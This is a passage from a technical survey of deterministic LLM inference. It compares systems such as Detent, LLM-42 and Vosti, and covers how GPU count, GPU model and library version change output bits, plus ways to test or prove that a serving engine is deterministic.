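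Xin and colleagues tested Detent in vLLM and SGLang, with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s. Detent's time per output token was 1.04–1.17 times that of the ordinary engine when averaged over the loads in each type of workload, and 1.01–1.22 times for individual loads. The comparison seems fair to the ordinary engines, because Detent's matrix and all-reduce kernels were slightly slower than theirs.

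### Detent compared with LLM-42

Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on one H100, using Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the share of requests that LLM-42 had to answer deterministically, while Detent answered every request deterministically in all tests. The table shows Detent's speedup over LLM-42, and a figure below 1 means LLM-42 was faster.

| Deterministic share in LLM-42 | Response time, chats, 12 requests per second | Response time, chats, 18 requests per second | Offline throughput, chats | Offline throughput, long documents |
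|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.02 | 3.25 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 3.95 | 5.15 | 2.15 | 1.22 |

LLM-42 had a small advantage only on long documents, and only when up to 20% of requests were deterministic. Requests with long documents and short answers spend more of their time in prompt processing, which LLM-42 doesn't need to check.

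Detent's median response time in the chat tests was 3.5–5.1% above the ordinary engine's. Together with the first row of the table, this implies that LLM-42 was about 20–26% slower than the ordinary engine when only 2% of requests were deterministic. Gond and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 3%. The new version of LLM-42 responded about as quickly as the original on the same GPU, so the larger slowdown probably comes from improvements in ordinary SGLang that LLM-42 doesn't share.

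The offline comparison is less certain. In the test Xin and colleagues had planned, their version of LLM-42 failed to match the original by 44%. They attribute the gap to large speedups in SGLang's deterministic mode, which the test used as its reference point. They then changed the test to compare LLM-42's throughput directly, and the two versions differed by only 1.3%.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

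Detent uses different kernels from SGLang's deterministic mode, so it can give different answers. Xin and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Detent's accuracy differed from that of SGLang's mode by −0.15 to +0.53 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

They also ran the problems at three levels of load. The ordinary engine's text changed on 790 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 with Llama-3.1-70B. Detent's text was identical at the two higher loads but could differ at the lowest, where the tuned settings split the attention sums and those for the higher loads did not. A prover who uses Detent therefore has to record its settings, since a verifier with the same model and engine but different settings may get different bits.

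Reinforcement learning is a stricter test because training recomputes every token's probability. Over 100 training steps with Llama-3.1-8B, Detent and a training program using the same kernels and settings computed bit-for-bit identical probabilities for every token. With ordinary software, only 1.0–47.7% of the probabilities matched. Detent took 3% longer than the ordinary engine to generate each token, and a complete training step took at most 4% longer per token.

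Exact agreement may also make training more stable. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500 with ordinary software. With Detent, it reached 0.843 by step 600. The test compared one run of each system, on a training recipe already known to collapse in BF16. Detent took 1.18 times as long per token, mostly because of the training program.

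### When traffic differs from the sample

An ordinary engine adapts its kernels to every batch, but Detent can't do that without changing the output bits. Using one set of tuning values for all loads of the same type added only 1.1% to the time per token for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with tuning each load separately.

Using values tuned for another type of traffic can be much slower. When Qwen3-30B-A3B processed long documents with values tuned for chats, each token took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right values. In that case, the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. The largest slowdown for Llama-3.1-70B was only 1.22 times.

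An operator can retune the system when traffic changes, but must make sure no batch mixes old and new values. For verification, each answer would also need a record of which values produced it. The solver has to run again for a new engine version or a different GPU.

### What each system requires

| | LLM-42 | CoRun | BlockLock-Rows | Detent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kernels | Almost none | Almost none | None | Batch-invariant attention, all-reduce and others |
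| Suitable traffic | Few deterministic requests | Many requests at once | Fixed batch size and similar prompt lengths | Close to the sample used for tuning |
| Reuses earlier turns of a conversation | No | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Poor case | 3.9–5.1 times Detent's response time when all requests are deterministic | Slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode with one request and over 64 rows | 43.5% more time on a code-editing batch | 4.17 times the tuned time per token |
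| What a verifier needs to match | Shape of the checking pass | Number of decode rows and size of prompt chunks | Batch size and row widths | Values of the pins |

No study has compared all four systems on the same hardware and workload. Every direct comparison comes from the newer system's developers, who set up the older system themselves. Still, the systems' requirements suggest different uses. LLM-42 fits a service where customers occasionally ask for a repeatable answer, although Detent was faster for chats even in that case. If every answer must be verifiable, LLM-42 loses its main advantage. CoRun is then the simpler choice for large offline jobs, and Detent is better for a server with a varying number of users, provided that someone maintains its kernels and selection code. BlockLock's low overhead is promising for small batches, but it hasn't been tested with requests that arrive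 and finish at different times.

The methods can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues suggest using batch-invariant kernels for prompts and CoRun's fixed shape for decoding. Prompts could then share a batch, which would reduce CoRun's largest source of lost time, while decoding would keep the faster ordinary kernels. Many large services already run prompts and decoding on separate GPUs, which would make this split easier. Nobody has published timings for the combination.

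## Do the bits survive a change of GPU count, GPU model or library version?

The bits often don't survive these changes. Changing the number of GPUs that share each layer can change the bits by regrouping some sums, even with batch-invariant kernels. Special kernels can prevent this, but they took 22–63% longer than ordinary software in their developers' tests. A different GPU model can change the bits because its matrix units round differently, and no software setting alters those units. A new library version changes the bits only if it changes the arithmetic or the choice of kernels. A verifier who lacks the prover's GPU can reproduce some computations exactly by imitating the GPU's rounding on a CPU.

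### Two and four GPUs group the same sum differently

Suppose a layer adds four partial sums, p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.0016, p₃ = 0.0016 and p₄ = 0.0027, and rounds to BF16 after every addition. With tensor parallelism, each GPU adds its own share, and an all-reduce then adds the GPUs' totals.

| GPUs | Order of additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄ | 1 |
| Two | (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄) | 1.0078125 |
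| Four, ring starts at GPU 1 | ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄ | 1 |
| Four, ring starts at GPU 2 | ((p₂ + p₃) + p₄) + p₁ | 1.0078125 |
| Four, ring starts at GPU 3 | ((p₃ + p₄) + p₁) + p₂ | 1.0078125 |
| Four, ring starts at GPU 4 | ((p₄ + p₁) + p₂) + p₃ | 1 |

The ring has four rows because the starting GPU depends on where the numbers sit in the data, so the same four numbers can give 1 in one part of the data and 1.0078125 in another.

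A fixed tree avoids this dependence on position. It always adds the totals of GPUs 1 and 2, adds those of GPUs 3 and 4, and then adds the two results, wherever the numbers are in the data. With four GPUs this always gives 1.0078125, the same as with two. But a single GPU that adds from left to right still gets 1. For one, two and four GPUs to give the same result, the additions inside each GPU have to follow the tree as well.

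### Which layers are affected

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to one of the two ways tensor parallelism divides a matrix multiplication. Let X be the inputs, W the weights and C the number of GPUs.

- In a column-parallel layer, GPU i holds some of the columns of W and computes XWᵢ. It computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect how the sums are grouped.
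- In a row-parallel layer, GPU i holds some of the rows of W and the matching columns of X. Every output is then a sum across GPUs, XW = X₁W₁ + … + X_C W_C, and changing C regroups it.

Engines use both column-parallel and row-parallel layers because a column-parallel layer splits its outputs across GPUs the same way a row-parallel layer splits its inputs, so the GPUs don't have to exchange data between the two. In a typical language model, the row-parallel layers are the last matrix multiplications in each attention block and each feed-forward block.

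Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU whole layers, so it doesn't regroup any sums. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got the same bits each time. Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and some of the requests, which amounts to changing the batch size.

Zhang and colleagues measured how tensor parallelism affects a model's answers to mathematics problems from the AIME 2024 competition. They ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with batches of 8, 16 and 32, using the same random seed in all 12 combinations. Ordinary software gave an average of 12 different answers per problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87.

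The ring probably explains that number. With two GPUs, the all-reduce performs only one addition, and a + b always equals b + a, so the starting point doesn't matter. One GPU and two GPUs should each give one answer across all three batch sizes, while four and eight GPUs can each give three, for a total of 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 answers.

Training results can also change with the number of GPUs. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* lists validation losses of 0.6035, 0.6010, 0.5864 and 0.6021 for a reward model trained with tensor parallelism over 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs. The order of additions may not be the only cause of these differences.

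### One tree within and across GPUs

To solve this problem, Zhang and colleagues developed Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which use one binary tree for the whole sum. The kernel cuts each long sum into tiles and treats each tile's partial sum as a leaf. With eight tiles, the order is always

((k₁ + k₂) + (k₃ + k₄)) + ((k₅ + k₆) + (k₇ + k₈)).

A single GPU performs all seven additions. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets, and the all-reduce performs the last addition. With four, each GPU adds one pair, and the all-reduce performs the remaining three additions.

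The proof that this works for any suitable number of GPUs is by induction. Write a ⊕ b for addition with rounding. For a single leaf, let T(k₁) = k₁. For a longer list whose length is a power of two, let T be T(first half) ⊕ T(second half). If C GPUs hold equal, consecutive shares L₁, …, L_C of the N tiles, and C is also a power of two, the claim is that

T(k₁, …, k_N) = T(T(L₁), …, T(L_C)).

With one GPU, both sides are the same by definition. Assume the claim holds for C/2 GPUs. The last addition in T(k₁, …, k_N) joins the tree for the first N/2 tiles to the tree for the last N/2. Each half of the tiles sits on C/2 GPUs, so the claim holds for each half, and joining the halves gives the claim for C. The proof never swaps or regroups an addition, so it holds however ⊕ rounds.

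A GPU can follow the tree without storing all its partial sums, because the kernel keeps only one temporary total for each level. When a second total reaches a level, the kernel adds the two and moves the result up a level, much like carrying a digit in binary addition. A GPU with eight tiles needs three temporary totals.

Some layers don't divide into a power-of-two number of tiles. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, each sum has 6,144 products, which makes 24 tiles of 256. The kernel can first add neighbouring tiles from left to right in groups of a fixed size. Groups of three, for instance, would leave eight leaves for the tree.

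The communication between GPUs also needed new code. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, has a tree method, but according to Zhang and colleagues it uses the tree only between machines and links the GPUs inside each machine in a chain. A chain can add in the same order for every batch, but how it groups the additions still depends on the number of GPUs. Their replacement adds in rounds. With four GPUs, GPU 2 first sends its total to GPU 1, and GPU 4 sends its total to GPU 3. GPU 3 then sends the combined total to GPU 1, which sends the final sum back to the others.

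With these kernels and batch-invariant ones for the other operations, each of four models produced identical text on two sets of mathematics problems for all combinations of GPU count and batch size. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens also matched exactly. This held on L40S and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, with each type tested separately.

When memory was scarce, vLLM split long prompts into chunks in ways the user could not control, and results varied from run to run even on one GPU with batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues avoided this for the largest model on two L40S cards by processing one request at a time, so that configuration didn't really test different batch sizes. A prover whose server runs short of memory could also get results that vary from run to run.

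### How much time the tree adds

Zhang and colleagues timed Qwen3-8B in SGLang on four H20 GPUs, with 64 requests per batch and various prompt and answer lengths. Batch-invariant kernels added about 10–33% to the normal running time, and the tree-based kernels added a further 5–30% of the normal time. With both, runs took 22–63% longer than normal, so r was 1.22–1.63 and throughput fell by 18–39%.

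Most of the tree's overhead came from matrix multiplication, which added 2–25%, while the all-reduce added at most about 10%. In BF16, the tree-based multiplication reached about 120 trillion operations per second with large batches, compared with 190 trillion for cuBLAS. Its temporary totals need extra memory traffic and additions. The whole model slows down less because only row-parallel layers use this kernel.

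These figures probably overstate the overhead that a fixed tree requires. The kernels lack several standard optimizations, and the SGLang mode they build on has become faster since it first appeared, as described earlier. The kernels also don't yet support the compressed number formats that many services use.

### Making training and serving agree

The tree-based kernels were designed for reinforcement learning, where serving and training often use different numbers of GPUs. The serving engine may split each layer across four GPUs for speed. The training program may use Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which stores the weights in pieces but lets each GPU multiply by complete matrices. The two programs then compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, even if both use batch-invariant kernels.

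In a test with vLLM on four GPUs and FSDP, the tree-based kernels gave every token the same probability in both programs. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. With the tree-based kernels, the share of test problems solved on the first attempt reached 73%, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary software. The test set had only 64 problems, so the difference between 73% and 68% is about three problems.

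If a prover serves a model on eight GPUs with these kernels, a verifier could check the result on one GPU, if it is the same GPU model and has enough memory. Without these kernels, the verifier has to use as many GPUs as the prover or imitate their grouping another way.

Newer kernels cover more ways of dividing the work. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes kernels that keep results the same across tensor parallelism, expert parallelism (which places a model's experts on different GPUs) and sequence parallelism (which divides a text's tokens among GPUs).

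### Tensor cores of different generations round differently

A fixed tree determines which tiles are added together, but not how the hardware adds the products inside a tile. Tensor cores add those products, and NVIDIA has changed tensor cores between generations.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out these differences by feeding chosen numbers to 11 GPU models. They then compared software models of the tensor cores with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, and corrected the models until the results matched. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 results, a tensor core works as follows:

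1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It lines up a fixed number of products, and the running total, with the largest of them. Bits too small for the available width are cut off.
3. It adds the remaining bits exactly, as if they were integers.
4. It cuts the result down to FP32.

The result depends on how many products the tensor core adds at once and how many bits it keeps, but not on the order of the additions in step 3, because those additions don't round.

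| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

The width alone can change a result. Suppose the products are 1 and four copies of 2⁻²⁵, and the rest are zero. An H100 keeps the small products, which add up to 2⁻²³, so the result is 1 + 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number above 1. An A100 truncates all four to zero before adding, so the result is 1.

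The number of products added at once also affects the result. Suppose the first product is 2³⁰, the second is −2³⁰, the ninth is 1 and the rest are zero. An A100 adds the first eight, which cancel, and then adds the 1, giving 1. An H100 aligns all 16 with 2³⁰, which pushes the 1 out of range, and gives 0. The exact answer is 1, so the newer GPU is less accurate here despite its greater width.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found the same grouping in independent tests and, like Khattak and Mikaitis, found that the L40S's generation behaves like the A100's. Yet their opening example is a sum of four products that comes to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The rules above give 0 on both, because the two small products, about 0.001 each, are lost when added together with 65,504. Something else must have differed in that example, such as the kernel or the instruction.

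Differences are larger for 8-bit inputs. An H100's 8-bit tensor-core instruction keeps 13 binary places, while a B200's keeps 25. Another H100 instruction first converts the 8-bit numbers to 16 bits and uses the 16-bit hardware, which groups the additions differently. So the same multiplication on the same card can give different bits depending on which instruction the kernel uses.

Matrix units from other manufacturers need their own models. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the same approach to AMD's data-centre GPUs.

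### Exponentials and square roots

GPUs also approximate some functions of a single number, such as the exponentials in attention and the reciprocal square root in RMSNorm. NVIDIA GPUs compute these in special-function units, using lookup tables that differ between generations. Cankaya found that the results can be up to two representable numbers away from the correctly rounded answer. They are repeatable on one GPU model but can differ on another.

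No setting makes one GPU model round like another. Software decides which instructions to run and in what order, but it can't change how a tensor-core instruction performs its additions. A kernel could avoid tensor cores and perform each addition separately on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the IEEE 754 standard. It would lose most of its speed, because tensor cores are at least ten times faster for some calculations, according to Badash and colleagues.

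### Which GPU models gave the same bits

Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, with the same prompt of 1,134 tokens. Every product repeated its own results exactly. Comparing the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, gave four groups:

- the A100 in its SXM and PCIe versions
- the A40
- the L40S
- the H100 in its NVL and PCIe versions, and the H200

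Results were identical within each group but differed between groups. Separate cards of the same GPU model also gave identical results, including A100s rented from two cloud companies. Manufacturers switch off defective cores, so two cards may have different cores disabled, but all cards of one product have the same number of working cores and the same tensor-core design.

Cankaya attributes the differences between groups to changes of architecture, but this can't fully explain them, because the A100 and A40 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and the A100 and L40S have equivalent 16-bit tensor cores in Khattak and Mikaitis's tests. Kernel selection is a likely cause. Libraries choose kernels partly by the GPU's architecture and number of cores, and different kernels can add the same numbers in different orders, even on GPUs with the same arithmetic.

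Using different GPU models also hides other discrepancies. Cankaya compared outputs from an A100 and an H100 with one additional setting changed, and divided the difference by the difference that hardware alone would cause. A ratio near 1 means that the verifier can't detect the changed setting.

| Changed setting | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Format of compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
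| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

A verifier with the wrong GPU model could still notice that the prover had used a different attention implementation, but it could not tell from the size of the difference between their results whether the prover had reported the right batch size or number of GPUs.

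### Library versions

The cuBLAS guarantee of identical bits, described earlier, applies only within one version of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, because the implementation may change between versions (NVIDIA, *cuBLAS*, 2026).

Only some CUDA updates change the bits. On A100s, Cankaya got identical hidden states and attention keys with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 in all 29 layers sampled. The release notes for that update list no new cuBLAS kernels for the A100. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1–5% of their size, and the differences built up from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes them to changes in cuBLAS 12.0 that affected which kernels the library selects.

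This is a large difference for two honest runs. A verifier who accepted deviations of 5% to allow for different library versions would also accept deviations that large from a dishonest prover. Recording the exact version takes little effort and removes the need for this allowance.

The PyTorch and driver versions need to be recorded along with the CUDA version. PyTorch has changed the order of additions in RMSNorm, and CUDA's mathematical functions can also change between versions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driver update can matter too. Some programs contain no finished machine code for the GPU they run on, so the driver produces it when the program loads. A new driver may produce different instructions from the same program.

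Yang and colleagues worked out cuBLAS's order of additions by testing and wrote their own kernels that match versions 12 and 13 bit for bit on three GPU models, except where a bug makes cuBLAS omit part of a sum. A verifier could use such kernels to reproduce old results after NVIDIA changes the order in a later version.

### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

A verifier may not need the prover's GPU, because a CPU can imitate each of the GPU's rounding steps. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that does this for matrix multiplication. It matched real tensor cores in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, and also reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The program doesn't cover attention, where the result also depends on how the kernel arranges its work.

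Cankaya built a CPU emulator for a complete language model, Qwen3-4B. It imitates the GPU at several levels:

- For tensor cores, it follows the steps described above, with the width and group size of each GPU model.
- For exponentials and similar functions, it looks up results recorded from the real hardware. The table for exponentials takes up 4 GB.
- For matrix multiplication, it adds the tiles in the same order as the GPU kernel. The order matters even when the running total is the only thing carried between tiles, because the size of that total determines which bits of the next products the tensor core cuts off.
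- Wherever the GPU writes a result to memory in BF16, the emulator rounds it to BF16 too.
- For the attention kernel FlashAttention-2, it also copies changes made by the compiler. In one place, the compiler combines a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, so the result rounds once instead of twice.

Emulating a GPU's results also requires knowing which kernel the GPU would use. The emulator was first written to match CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix library, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. Cankaya therefore queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would select for each matrix shape on each GPU model, and recorded the results in a catalogue. The kernels in the catalogue used only four patterns of addition.

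The emulator's results were exact in nearly all tests. For feed-forward blocks on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, every intermediate number matched the GPU's CUTLASS result. For an attention block on an A100 with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The emulator also reproduced a full pass through all 36 layers on an A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

The emulator lost this accuracy when it used the wrong kernel, even if it modelled the hardware correctly. Without the catalogue, 71% of the numbers it produced for one matrix multiplication on an L40 differed from cuBLAS's, usually by one or two units in the last place. A verifier therefore needs to know what software ran on the L40 as well as how the L40 rounds.

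### What the emulator could not reproduce

On an H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's results for one matrix multiplication were wrong. cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet, whose order of additions the emulator doesn't reproduce. With 250 tokens or more, the errors disappeared. Cankaya calls this an edge case, but it could be more common in decode, where the matrix has only one row per request, so even a busy server may have fewer than 250 rows.

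The tests also covered only part of what a real service does. They compared the emulator with the Transformers library, not with a serving engine such as vLLM, and most covered single blocks rather than the whole model. The attention tests used FlashAttention-2 on an A100, so they don't show that newer attention kernels on an H100 would match. The emulator doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks.

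Training would be harder to emulate because its gradient kernels may use atomic additions, and no emulator can predict the order in which those execute. To have a training run checked this way, a prover would first have to use deterministic gradient kernels like those described earlier, and someone would then have to model each one.

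## How can anyone check that a system is deterministic?

One mismatch between test runs proves that a system isn't deterministic, but no number of matches proves that it is. A mathematical proof can cover every possible batch, but only for a particular engine, model and set of kernels, and it assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected.

### Tests that change a request's surroundings

A typical test sends the same request several times while changing something that shouldn't affect the output, then compares the results. LMSYS's three tests of SGLang, described earlier, work this way.

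Zhao and colleagues checked CoRun with a test program from vLLM. For each of three large models, they ran 32 prompts one at a time and then all together, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6. Every token and its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) matched between the two runs. The test changes which other prompts are in the batch and where each prompt sits in it, but it generates at most eight tokens per prompt, so it covers only the start of an answer.

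Xin and colleagues tested Detent with 26 cases. In each case, they ran a request in a reference batch, ran it again, and compared the first 16 log-probabilities from the two runs bit for bit.

| What changes in the second run | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The other requests in the batch | 14 |
| The request's row | 4 |
| How much of the prompt is already in the prefix cache | 6 |

Detent and the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang passed every case that applied, plus nine harder cases with up to 32 neighbours. Ordinary SGLang failed 9 of the 26 cases with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A nondeterministic engine can therefore pass most of a test suite, so a short suite might miss the nondeterminism.

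A test suite can also miss nondeterminism caused by a setting it doesn't vary. In a separate test of seeded sampling, SGLang's deterministic mode gave repeatable answers when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. But the answers changed in all 20 cases where one other request in the batch used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, or top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. Customers on a public server often choose these settings themselves.

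### Why log-probabilities reveal more than tokens

In Chu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, changing the batch size altered the next token in 0.3–1.3% of steps. If steps were independent, comparing 16 tokens would detect the change only about 5–19% of the time.

The log-probability of token i at temperature 1 is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the z are the model's scores and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. It can therefore change even if the chosen token's own score stays the same. Suppose three candidates have scores of 5, 2 and 1, and rounding moves the second score to 2.015625, the next BF16 number. The model still picks the first token, but its log-probability changes from −0.0659 to −0.0666.

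Log-probabilities can miss changes too, because a very unlikely token contributes so little to the sum that a change in its score may disappear in rounding. Qi and colleagues compare the bits of the 20 highest scores as well as the text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of all candidate tokens, which is the strictest of these tests. If a prover publishes a hash of all the scores, only this last test checks everything the hash covers.

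### Why a passed test may not carry over

Engines switch kernels at particular sizes, so two batch sizes can agree while a third differs. Cankaya found that adding other requests to the batch generally changed a request's results in ordinary engines, but the differences began to disappear as prompts got longer. In prefill, they were gone at every batch size once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Someone who tested only long prompts would have concluded that these engines were batch-invariant. Similarly, in SGLang's tests of normal mode with FlashAttention-3, a shared prefix of 2,048 tokens produced ten distinct texts, while a 4,097-token prefix produced only one.

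Results for one model may also not hold for another. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on an H200 with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They varied the batch, the size of prompt chunks, whether tokens went through prefill or decode, and whether the engine reused a stored prefix. The table shows how many comparisons matched bit for bit.

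| Mode and attention library | Model | Batch | Chunks | Prefill or decode | Prefix reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, either library | Llama | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | Llama | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
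| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

The problem with Gemma arises partly because some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In both engines, FlashAttention-3 uses a limit on the context length of the whole batch to decide whether it must mask older tokens, and this decision also affects how it divides the sums. A request with a long context can therefore change the bits computed for another request in the same batch.

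SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, so a verifier who checked a complete answer in one pass would almost always get different scores than an honest prover. LMSYS's tests found no variation with this library, but they used an earlier version and a different model, and compared only text. Qin and colleagues caution that these mismatches may not be bugs, because the modes may not be meant to cover every variation.

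### What Vosti proves

Qin and colleagues built the serving engine Vosti so that they could prove it deterministic. With the model, hardware and software fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must get the same tokens and bit-identical scores at every position that both runs reach, even if batching, chunking and cache reuse differ.

The engine follows three main rules:

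- It chooses its kernels and their settings when it starts, without looking at the batch, and never changes them while serving.
- It reuses stored keys and values only for exactly the same preceding tokens. It finds candidates by hash, then compares the tokens themselves, so two texts with the same hash can't be confused.
- It never overwrites stored values that requests share. New values go into space private to one request.

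The proof's central claim is that every stored key and value has the same bits that a fresh computation of the same text would give. This is true at the start because the cache is empty. If it is true before a step, the step computes each request's scores from correct stored values, so the scores and the new keys and values also match those of a fresh computation. The claim therefore remains true after every step. Equal scores and equal sampling states give equal tokens, so two runs of the same request stay identical. Qin and colleagues checked this argument with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs.

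This proof treats each kernel as an unknown function of one request's data. A separate proof has to show that the real kernels behave that way, by establishing a contract for each one. For matrix multiplication, let F_M(A, W) be the kernel's output for a batch A of M tokens and weights W. The contract is

F_M(A, W)ₓ = F₁(Aₓ, W)

for every M, every A and every row x. Each token gets the same bits as it would alone. A program pairs the operations in the two runs and proves that corresponding operations happen in the same order on equal inputs.

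When a GPU computes attention for a long prompt, the block of queries that contains a given token may visit keys that come after that token. The kernel masks those keys, but visiting them could still affect rounding, as it does in vLLM's Triton kernel. Vosti's kernel leaves its running totals unchanged when every key in a block is masked, and the proof shows that these extra visits don't change a single bit.

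### What the proof assumes, and how fast Vosti runs

The proof assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU carry out the operations as written, and that the program that checks the kernels and the link between the two proofs are both correct. It also assumes that attention never encounters infinite or undefined values, which the engine doesn't check for while running. Tests on seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters support these assumptions, with all 5,488 comparisons matching in every bit.

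Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are correct, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

Vosti's speed tests used an H200 NVL. With four requests at a time, Vosti decoded 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, although it processed prompts more slowly than both vLLM and SGLang. In a simulation of four long conversations, where decoding took more than 90% of the time, it finished 1.14–2.20 times as fast as that mode. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' normal modes. The proof adds nothing to the running time, so the slowdown comes from the fixed kernels.

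Rechecking the proof takes about 53 seconds for the engine and 17 seconds for a typical set of kernels. Writing the proof took much more work, with almost 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of engine code. A prover who wanted a new feature might have to extend both the code and the proof.

### Recovering a closed kernel's order of additions

Vosti's method needs a kernel's source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues instead work out cuBLAS's order of additions from its outputs. They set every product in a sum to zero except 1,024, −1,024 and a number r too small to change 1,024 in FP32. The sum comes out as zero if r is added to a running total of 1,024, and as r if the two large numbers cancel separately.

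Suppose a kernel adds eight numbers in two groups of four, and r is in position 1:

| Positions of 1,024 and −1,024 | Sum of positions 1–4 | Sum of positions 5–8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,024 | −1,024 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | r | 0 | r |

The output first becomes r when the pair starts at position 5, so the first group ends at position 4. Tensor cores add several products without rounding in between, so the actual test puts r in a different instruction from the large numbers. In one multiplication with 576 products per sum, this method showed that cuBLAS split each sum into three parts of 192.

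There are too many matrix shapes to test each one this way. But cuBLAS can return the algorithm it would use for a given shape, and the set of possible algorithms is finite. Yang and colleagues recorded the order of additions in each algorithm and wrote Triton kernels that add in the same order. On an NVIDIA GB300, they compared these kernels with cuBLAS on 110,813 random FP16 shapes, using ten sets of inputs for each. The results matched in every bit for all but 60 shapes.

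The other 60 hit the bug mentioned earlier, which makes cuBLAS leave out part of the sum. For sums of 8,648 products, for example, cuBLAS gave nine thread blocks 960 products each, which covered only 8,640. With both matrices full of ones, the output was 8,640 instead of 8,648. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't use the affected algorithm.

Triton kernels that matched cuBLAS's order exactly were nearly as fast as other Triton kernels. For larger multiplications, the matching kernels reached 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed, while PyTorch's automatically generated Triton kernels, which could use any order, reached 61–88%.

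### Making a compiler keep the order

In Triton, the order of additions normally depends on how the compiler distributes the numbers among threads. Changing the number of threads to gain speed can therefore change the bits of the result. Yang and colleagues added a compiler mode that always adds neighbouring numbers first, then neighbouring sums, and so on. The compiler can then move numbers between threads without changing the result, and it does so to avoid slow exchanges between groups of threads.

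In tests on a GB300 and an H100, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed of kernels with no fixed order, and some were faster. The slowest reached 57% of that speed, which corresponds to r = 1.75.

### Comparing compiled kernels without running them

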